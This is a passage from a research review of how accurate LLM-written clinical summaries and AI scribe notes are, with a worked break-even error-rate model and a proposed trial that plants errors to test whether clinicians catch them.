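### Causes that the data can't support

Clinicians may want to know why a reading changed, but home data rarely show this. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, asked three small LLMs to explain unusual days in college students' sleep, activity or mood. They checked 14,922 explanations for 16 ways an explanation can go beyond the data. An LLM did most of the marking. When the models had few restrictions, the average explanation went beyond the data in slightly more than two of these ways.

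The most common problem was that the models named causes the data didn't support. Across three datasets, the explanations failed 30% to 39% of the checks on causes. The models usually described the unusual day correctly and kept events in order, but then attributed the change to something like stress or fatigue. Telling the models to stay within the data cut the overall score by about 40%.

Giving the models more data didn't reliably help. The score fell from 0.165 to 0.102 in one dataset but stayed at about 0.17 in another. Zhu and colleagues think the risk is greatest when the data are rich enough to suggest an explanation but not to establish it. Several months of blood pressure, sleep and step counts seem to fit this description. However, the researchers had asked for an explanation, which encourages models to name a cause. A plain request for a summary might produce fewer causal claims.

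In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026) tested summaries written for patients. Three LLMs summarised 500 simulated daily records of menstrual and wearable data, and an automatic checker flagged 24% of the summaries' claims as unsupported. Instructing the models to stay close to the evidence reduced this to 19% but made the text harder to read.

Automatic checks like these can also be wrong. Another of Ayadi and colleagues' measures seemed to show that the added instructions made models suggest more diagnoses that the data didn't support, but nearly all of these were mentions of pregnancy in explanations of fertility. Once the researchers excluded them, the rate was close to zero.

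### Notes on clinic visits

There is more evidence on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 notes they produced. One AI model searched for possible errors. The same model and a second one from another company then tried to refute each error, and a third model settled disagreements.

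After this process, 31.3% of the notes still contained at least one error. The scribes had no access to a patient record, and access might have prevented some of the errors. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of the notes contained an error.

Some of the errors could have affected treatment. One note replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for cramps, with a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In a consultation about chest pain, the note recorded an aspirin allergy although the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible. That mistake could lead doctors to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. A summary of home data might also fill gaps, for example by describing a patient's blood pressure as stable during two weeks when she took no readings.

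The error rate depends heavily on how reviewers count errors. Fox and colleagues repeated the review on about a fifth of the notes using different standards, and found errors in 28% to 97% of them. The reviewing models accepted 9.3% of the possible errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one.

Two clinicians checked samples of the accepted errors. One agreed with 20 of 21 and the other with all 12. But they also judged all 13 rejected errors mixed into these samples to be real. The strict count may therefore be too low, or clinicians may tend to agree that something is an error once it has been flagged, which would be a form of automation bias.

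Fox and colleagues also cite a company's study of its own scribe, in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2%. The software may have flagged errors that weren't there, or the clinicians may have missed most of the errors.

Doctors who reviewed their own AI-drafted notes found fewer serious problems. Medical Economics (2026) describes a 2024 pilot with 31 physicians. Of 356 notes, 18% left something out and 11.5% contained invented material, but 94.7% had no significant errors. The AI scribes have probably changed since the pilot.

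### Summaries of hospital records

A tool that summarises a patient's record has to choose from far more text than a scribe does. Bodanki and colleagues evaluated one at a group of seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), it used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Using so few can be reasonable, since many hospital notes repeat each other or concern old problems, but it also creates many opportunities to leave out something important.

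An automated detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements in 671 summaries, or about seven in a typical 60-statement summary. The article calls these statements fabricated, which is stronger than the evidence allows. After developing the detector, researchers compared its results with physicians' judgements on only five summaries, and the two differed on about 3% of statements. If the detector made mistakes at the same rate elsewhere, the true figure could be between about 9% and 15%.

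Error rates per sentence can't be compared directly with error rates per note. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) describes a study in which doctors found invented material in 1.47% of sentences. If a note has 30 sentences and the errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of containing at least one. That is close to the older result in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025), where 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained invented information and 47% left out something relevant. Most of those errors were minor, with an average harm score of 0.57 out of 7.

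Stanford's pilot of AI-drafted discharge summaries shows that they can help a hospital despite such errors. Physicians used the AI text in 57% of 384 discharges, and the main concern was missing details, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Stanford (2026) describes a summary that highlighted a patient's anaemia, which her physician wasn't fully aware of and the patient's primary care team needed to know about. The summary hadn't saved the physician much time, she said, but it told her something she might have missed, a benefit that a count of errors in summaries would not capture.

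### Errors in what clinicians write

Clinicians make mistakes in their own summaries too. A study at the University of California, San Francisco found an average of 2.91 errors per LLM-written summary of a hospital stay and 1.82 per physician-written summary. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by a scribe company that found invented material in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. In both studies, the AI figure was roughly 1.6 times the physicians'.

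Ratings of overall quality are more mixed. Fox and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which reviewers rated notes from 11 AI scribes below those from 18 people on every aspect of quality. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that AI scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

But LLMs did better in *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, which compared one-line summaries of emergency patients. Blinded reviewers preferred the LLM's summary in 50.5% of cases and the physician's in 38.4%. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that AI drafts reduced safety risks where rushed physicians had been writing incomplete summaries. LLMs may have a larger advantage when the information is already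 written down and the physician has little time.

These comparisons are only partly relevant to home data, because clinicians rarely write summaries of home readings. Without an LLM summary, a clinician would usually either look at a chart or not look at the data at all.

### The break-even error rate

To decide whether a summary is worth having, we need to know how much a correct one helps and how much a wrong one hurts. Suppose a correct summary raises the share of right decisions by B percentage points compared with charts alone, and a wrong one lowers it by H points. If a fraction e of the summaries are wrong, the average change is:

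(1 − e) × B − e × H

This is positive, and the summaries help on average, as long as:

e < B ÷ (B + H)

For example, if B is 10 and H is 25, the break-even error rate is 10 ÷ 35, or about 29%. If 5% of the summaries are wrong, the correct ones raise the share of right decisions by 9.5 percentage points and the wrong ones lower it by 1.25, for a net gain of about 8 points.

Those values are invented, and nobody has measured B and H for summaries of home data. We can work them out for two other tools from the experiments with medical students and with CORA, the system that answered dermatology questions:

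| Tool | Gain when right (B) | Loss when wrong (H) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug alerts, medical students | 41 points | 29 points | 59% |
| CORA, physicians | 16 points | 18 points | 47% |
| Invented summary | 10 points | 25 points | 29% |
| Invented summary with a small benefit | 2 points | 25 points | 7% |

The published counts imply that CORA was wrong on two of its 16 questions, or 12.5%. That is far below its break-even rate, so physicians did better overall even though CORA misled some of them. The figure for alerts covers only dangerous prescriptions that students missed. Including the safe medicines they left out because of false alerts would lower it.

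These high break-even rates don't justify accepting a tool that is wrong 40% of the time, because clinicians would soon stop trusting it, and B and H would both change. The last row of the table may be closer to the truth for home data. The cardiac study found little measurable benefit from adding summaries to charts and didn't score the clinicians' plans, so B could be close to zero. If B is zero, any harmful errors make the summaries worse than charts alone.

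"Wrong" also has to mean the same thing throughout the calculation. Many of the 31.3% of scribe notes that contained errors would not have led a clinician to a worse decision, so the average loss from them would probably be much less than 25 points. Comparing the 31.3% with the 29% in the example therefore doesn't show that scribes do more harm than good. The accurate summary that omits the high mornings does count as wrong here, because it can lead to the wrong decision.

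### When some mistakes matter more than others

The formula treats every decision as equally important. To drop this assumption, we can multiply H by a factor k, which is how much worse the average lost decision is than the average gained one:

e < B ÷ (B + k × H)

Suppose correct summaries mostly help clinicians adjust exercise plans, while wrong ones make them miss dangerous blood pressure. If each of those misses is five times as bad as a poorer exercise plan, the break-even error rate in the example falls from 29% to about 7%. If each is ten times as bad, the rate falls to about 4%. But if summaries mostly help by revealing serious problems, like the anaemia at Stanford, and their errors are mostly trivial, a higher error rate would be acceptable.

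An average can also hide harm to the patients who most need attention. Suppose ten of 100 patients need a change in treatment, and five of the 100 summaries are misleading. The overall error rate is 5%, well below 29%. But a summary can omit an abnormal pattern only if the patient has one, so all five misleading summaries might belong to the ten patients who need a change. The error rate for those ten is then 50%, and their share of right decisions falls by 7.5 points on average. For each of the other 90, the share rises by 10 points, perhaps because clinicians order fewer unnecessary tests. The summaries would improve decisions on average while making care worse for the sickest patients, so hospitals need separate error rates for patients who need action and patients who don't.

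### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

The formula also treats H as fixed, but H may rise as the summaries improve. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When targets are rare, people seem to give up sooner and to need more evidence before they say they have found one.

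Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found much the same with experts in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). They added a set of mammograms to radiologists' normal screening work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set. When half of the mammograms showed cancer, radiologists missed 12% of the same cancers. In an earlier laboratory study, Gur and colleagues (2003) found no clear effect of prevalence on how well radiologists read chest images, but they didn't test rates as low as those in screening.

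These experiments concern images, and checking a paragraph against a chart is a different task. But the effect seems likely to apply there, since people also watch reliable software less closely.

A more accurate model would probably be safer even if clinicians noticed a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a wrong summary does 50 points of harm unless a clinician notices the error, in which case it does none. If 10% of summaries are wrong and clinicians notice half of the errors, the average harm from a wrong summary, H, is 25 points and the average gain per summary is 6.5 points. If a new model is wrong only 2% of the time but clinicians notice just one error in ten, H rises to 45, but the average gain also rises, to 8.9 points.

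In this example, H can't rise above 50, because at worst clinicians miss every error. Halving the error rate would therefore make up for even a complete loss of vigilance. This holds only if the remaining errors are no more serious than the old ones, which is far from certain. A new model might stop making arithmetic mistakes, which do little harm unless they move a value across a threshold, but still leave out high morning readings.

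## A trial that would settle the question

A trial could test whether fluent summaries make clinicians miss more errors by showing groups of clinicians the same patients' data in different formats, with errors in some of the texts. Researchers would then count how many patients who need action each group fails to flag. No published or registered trial appears to do this with home readings. About 170 clinicians would be enough to detect a fairly large difference between prose and charts, but the effect of fluency alone is probably smaller, so detecting it would require more clinicians.

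### Four formats and one decision

Each clinician would review a series of patients in one of four formats:

| Group | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|
| Charts | Charts of the readings |
| Prose | A fluent paragraph written by an LLM |
| List | The same statements in plain note form |
| Prose and charts | The paragraph beside the charts |

The prose and list groups get the same facts, omissions and errors, so comparing them isolates the effect of the writing. Comparing the prose group with the group that gets only charts tests the format as a whole. Comparing the group that gets both prose and charts with the charts-only group tests whether adding a summary helps.

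To keep the statements identical, the researchers could write the list first, have an LLM turn it into prose, and check the result line by line. Both versions should be about equally long and equally confident in tone, since length and confidence affect readers separately from fluency. Models often join facts with "because" or "as a result", which adds causal claims that aren't in the list. Removing these words makes the test fairer but the prose slightly less fluent than what clinicians would see in practice.

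In every group, a button would open a table of all the readings, so people who saw only the paragraph could still find a fact it left out. The software would record who pressed the button, as Ibrahim and colleagues recommend.

The clinician would then decide whether the patient needs action before the next routine visit, a decision they could make with any of the formats. The charts should be chosen by someone who doesn't know which patients need action, because someone who knew could easily pick charts that make the answer obvious or hide it.

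Assigning each clinician to a single format is safer than letting each try several, because a clinician who catches an error in a paragraph may become suspicious of the next list. Separate groups do require more people. Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, tested an LLM tool for searching patient records with only 20 participants, each of whom worked both with and without it.

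### Choosing the patients and planting the errors

The trial should use real patients' data. Pakianathan and colleagues used ChatGPT to write code that generated random readings, which protects privacy but may not reproduce the gaps and odd patterns in real home data. Before anyone writes a summary, a panel of clinicians with plenty of time and all the readings would decide which patients need action. Different people should prepare the summaries, unlike in the neonatal experiments, where the same clinicians wrote the summaries and set the correct answers.

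A set of 60 patients might look like this:

| Patient | Text | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Needs action | States a falsehood that hides the problem | 3 |
| Needs action | Leaves out the fact that reveals the problem | 3 |
| Needs action | Correct | 6 |
| Needs no action | Correct | 48 |

For example, a falsehood might change a true average of 143 to 133, which moves the patient below the 135 threshold. The patient with high morning readings and a correct weekly average of 133 would belong in the second row.

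Researchers can use real omissions in the trial. In *OmitEHR* (2026), software ranked facts that LLM-written accounts of 25 hospital stays might have left out, and two clinicians reviewed the top ten for each account. In 24 of the 25 accounts, both clinicians confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission. But they often disagreed. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 candidates, but both confirmed only 71. The panel therefore needs to agree on which omissions matter before the trial begins.

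The order of the cases matters too. *Evaluation of the Pediatric Regional Anesthesia Time‐Out Checklist*, a simulation study, put errors in four of 12 scenarios, but never in the first scenario or in two consecutive ones. A similar rule would give clinicians time to settle in and make it less likely that catching one error makes them more alert to the next.

Most of the patients need no action, partly so that researchers can count false alarms. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* tested whether reviewers notice errors in radiotherapy plans, and the reviewers often flagged plans that had nothing wrong with them. Counting only the errors they caught would have overstated how well they did.

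### How many clinicians it would take

Suppose prose readers miss 50% of the patients whose texts are faulty, and chart readers, who review the same patients without seeing the texts, miss 35%. The 50% is plausible because cancer specialists found an average of only 47.8% of the errors planted in complex discharge summaries (Targeted Oncology, 2026). The 35% is a guess, since nobody has measured it.

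Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of a false positive. The standard formula for the number of cases per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.50 − 0.35)² ≈ 167

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The middle part measures how much the results vary by chance. The last part is the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases.

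This formula treats every case as independent, but a careless clinician will tend to miss several. If each clinician reads six faulty cases and the correlation between her results is 0.1, researchers have to multiply the 167 by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.5. That makes about 251 cases, or 42 clinicians per group and 168 in all. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Miss rates to tell apart | Faulty cases per clinician | Correlation | Clinicians per group |
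|---|---|---|---|
| 35% and 50% | 6 | 0.1 | 42 |
| 35% and 50% | 6 | 0.2 | 56 |
| 35% and 50%, left-out facts only | 3 | 0.1 | 67 |
| 40% and 50% | 6 | 0.1 | 97 |
| 45% and 50% | 6 | 0.1 | 391 |

The fourth row may be the most realistic for fluency. In Park and colleagues' experiment, changing only the tone made a difference of about ten points. If fluency has a similar effect, the prose and list groups need nearly 100 clinicians each, and a trial with 42 could easily miss it. The third row matters because left-out facts are probably the hardest errors to catch, and a trial that can only test all errors together might not show whether prose makes them harder to catch.

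Earlier trials have not always allowed for clustering. AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) is the registration of the Lahore trial in which ChatGPT gave physicians wrong diagnoses. It lists a planned 25 doctors per group and a detectable difference of 8 percentage points, but no clustering, although each doctor would diagnose six cases. If the calculation treated those cases as independent, it understated the smallest difference the trial could detect, though the actual effect was large enough to detect anyway.

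Cases differ, as clinicians do, so if everyone reviews the same six faulty texts, one whose errors are unusually hard to spot could distort the whole result. *Bridging the experience gap*, in which 48 physicians each answered 20 questions about anaesthesia, used a statistical model that allowed for differences among physicians and among questions. The trial should do the same and draw its patients from a larger pool, so that the results apply to more than a handful of texts.

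The proportion of faulty cases also determines how many cases each clinician has to read. If half were faulty, 12 would be enough, but people miss more errors when errors are rare, so the trial would probably make clinicians look more watchful than they are. With one faulty case in ten, each clinician has to read 60, and the whole trial involves 10,080 reviews. Even one in ten may be too high for some kinds of error, in which case the trial would underestimate how many errors clinicians miss in practice.

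### Missing more without seeing less

Clinicians who read the prose could miss more patients either because the text makes it harder to tell who needs action or because it makes them less willing to flag anyone. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes two people who remember equally well but score 84% and 74% on a memory test only because the second says "yes" more readily.

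In the trial, a hit is a patient whom the clinician correctly flags, and a false alarm is one whom she flags unnecessarily. The ability to tell the patients apart is called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and c measures how much evidence she wants before she flags someone:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] ÷ 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(65%) is 0.39 and z(5%) is −1.64. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more reluctance to flag. Suppose the trial produces these results:

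| Group | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 65% | 12% | 1.56 | 0.39 |
| Prose | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |

Prose readers' miss rate is 15 percentage points higher, but they distinguish patients who need action from those who don't about as well as chart readers do. They flag fewer patients, perhaps because the paragraph sounds calm. If they flagged readily enough to catch 65% of the patients who need action, their false-alarm rate would rise only to about 10%. A clinic with these results should first try telling its staff to flag more readily, since it might not need to rewrite the summaries.

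Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom need action, prose readers would still miss 15 more than chart readers (50 compared with 35), but they would also call in 63 fewer people unnecessarily. Charts are the better choice if missing a patient who needs action is more than about four times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, which seems likely for dangerous blood pressure.

Benk and Miller (2026) found something similar in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They asked 290 members of the public whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, with different kinds of AI help or none. Overall accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. But compared with people who worked alone, those who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say "yes", while those who could explore the evidence without a recommendation needed roughly the same amount. Knowing more about the task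 improved d′ but did not prevent the shift. These were word puzzles, and the shift was towards saying "yes", so we can't tell from this experiment which way a summary would push a clinician.

Signal detection can also describe how well people judge the text itself. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose this approach for human checks on AI output in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. A hit is an error that the reader catches. A tendency to accept the text isn't necessarily a fault. In a model from *Beyond AI advice* (2026), leaning towards AI advice improves people's performance when the AI is more accurate than they are and worsens it when the AI is less accurate. The trial should therefore ask those who read the text whether they think each summary is wrong, but only after they have decided about the patient, so that the question doesn't prompt them to check.

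The calculation assumes that the evidence for both kinds of patient follows bell curves of equal width, which may be false if a few texts are very misleading. It also fails when someone flags all or none of her patients, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. Wixted describes a correction that would count six hits out of six as 5.5 out of six, but this is crude with so few cases. Asking clinicians to rate their confidence on a six-point scale would let researchers compare hits and false alarms at several thresholds and rely less on the bell curves.

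### What each view predicts

If fluent prose makes clinicians check less carefully, prose readers should miss more patients than list readers when the text is faulty, and should open the readings less often. If prose and list readers do equally badly and chart readers do better, the problem is what the text includes or leaves out, and plainer writing won't fix it. But a small trial that finds no difference between prose and list would not rule out an effect of fluency.

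If written summaries help, clinicians with both summaries and charts should miss fewer patients who need action than clinicians with charts alone. Half of the summaries for these patients are faulty in this trial, so a simple average of the miss rates for correct and faulty summaries would understate the benefit of software that makes fewer errors. Suppose clinicians with both formats miss 20% of these patients when the summary is correct and 45% when it is faulty, while those with charts alone miss 35% either way. The simple average for both formats is 32.5%, only slightly better than charts alone. But if real software gets only one in ten of these patients wrong, the average falls to 22.5%, a large improvement. Reporting the two rates separately would let each hospital use its own software's error rate in the break-even calculation.

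If clinicians miss errors mainly because checking takes time and effort, those who read prose should catch about as many errors as those who read lists, and showing the charts beside the prose should help more than any change in style. Clinicians should also miss more errors when time is short, especially if they have to click a button to see the readings.

More than one view could be right. For example, fluency might do harm only when the readings are a click away, and make no difference when the chart is in view. The four groups can't test this, because none of them sees the list beside the charts. A fifth group that did would be worth adding if enough clinicians volunteered.

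### Time limits and learning

Ideally, the trial would give clinicians ten patients and 20 minutes and let them divide the time themselves. Checking one patient would then leave less time for the others, as it does in a clinic. Without a time limit, clinicians might check far more than they would at work. With a strict limit on each patient, they couldn't use time saved on an easy case for a difficult one. Some sessions could allow 30 minutes instead, to test whether clinicians miss fewer errors when they have more time.

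Six of these sessions, one a week, would cover all 60 patients in a total of two to three hours. At the pace of the cardiac rehabilitation study, 60 patients would take five to seven hours.

Spreading the sessions out would also show whether clinicians change with practice. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, an LLM tool gave a "red" output when it found problems with a clinician's decisions. The share of visits that began with a red output fell from 45% to 35% during the study, apparently because clinicians learned to avoid these problems. Clinicians who read summaries might learn to check less, because most summaries are correct and nobody tells them which errors they missed. The trial should therefore not tell them until the end.

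Each clinician would see only six faulty cases, so changes in the miss rate over six weeks would be hard to detect. How often clinicians open the readings would be a more sensitive measure, because all 60 cases contribute to it.

### Planting errors ethically

Nobody should put false statements into summaries that clinicians use to treat patients. Using old readings avoids this danger, because a missed problem in the trial can't affect anyone's care. But the panel might find a patient whose dangerous readings nobody acted on, so the researchers need a way to alert that patient's clinic before they remove the names.

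The clinicians also need protection, because their results could embarrass them or worry their employers. They should give consent, and the researchers should keep individual scores private. The researchers should tell them that some summaries may contain errors, but not how many or which ones. This warning could make them more careful than usual, though hospitals give similar warnings about real AI tools. At the end, the researchers should explain every planted error so that no clinician leaves believing one.

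An independent ethics board should review the plan, and the researchers should register it before they start. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital that met neither condition. The ethics board that ruled approval unnecessary belonged to the parent company of the hospital's commercial partner, and the researchers registered the trial only afterwards. They said registration had not seemed mandatory because the participants were clinicians, not patients. They had fixed their outcomes and analysis before enrolling anyone, but registering the trial first would have made this easier for outsiders to confirm.

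*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022), known as DECIDE-AI, lists 27 items that studies of clinical AI should report. It covers small studies in which the AI affects real patients' care, so it doesn't strictly apply to a simulation. It is still useful here because it treats the software's users as study participants and includes reporting how their performance changes with practice. It leaves out trust because the experts who developed it found no accepted way to measure it. Following the guideline makes a study easier to judge, but Vasey and colleagues point out that it doesn't make the study good.

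After the simulation, researchers could run a small live study using DECIDE-AI as a guide. They could add a few invented patients to clinicians' ordinary lists, much as researchers once added mammograms to radiologists' normal work. Clinicians would need to agree to this in advance, and the software would have to cancel any orders for the invented patients.

### Trials already under way

Several recent and registered trials cover part of the question. *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes* (Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing format. Physicians in the trial wrote case summaries and care plans for complex patients. Summarised and visualised information improved their work, but access to more notes did not. Because the trial combined summaries with visual displays, it can't show which of the two helped.

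Gao and colleagues found that clinicians finished tasks 37.6% faster with their tool, which links each claim to its source, and that the quality of the clinicians' work did not fall by more than an acceptable margin. They measured the quality of the finished work, not how many of the tool's errors the clinicians caught. An automated checker flagged some of the tool's claims as errors, but most of the flagged claims that people reviewed were correct. A trial with planted errors avoids these false alarms because the researchers already know where the errors are.

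Most of the registered trials concern workload:

| Trial | Participants | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* | 284 physicians | Whether summaries of patients' records reduce mental workload over 90 days |
| LLM-drafted handoffs, listed by Syfrah | 90 hospital doctors | Time spent writing handoffs, and exhaustion |
| Veeva's *AI tool to reduce clinician documentation burden* | Clinicians, number not listed | An AI summary tool against the usual review of records |
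| Veeva's *The accuracy and efficacy of large language model written hospital course summaries* | 786 patients | Summaries that physicians edit from an LLM draft |

The last trial may show whether LLM drafts make hospital records less accurate. None of the four trials appears to include planted errors or to compare prose with charts of home readings. In UCLA's trial, "chart" means the patient's medical record, not a graph.

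The two trials from Lahore did plant errors, but only in diagnostic advice. Their basic method would work for home readings if the researchers added groups with charts and plain lists. Large workload trials could also test whether months of using summaries had made physicians miss more errors, by ending with a few sessions with simulated patients. UCLA's trial has 142 physicians in each group, more than three times the 42 needed to detect a 15-point difference.
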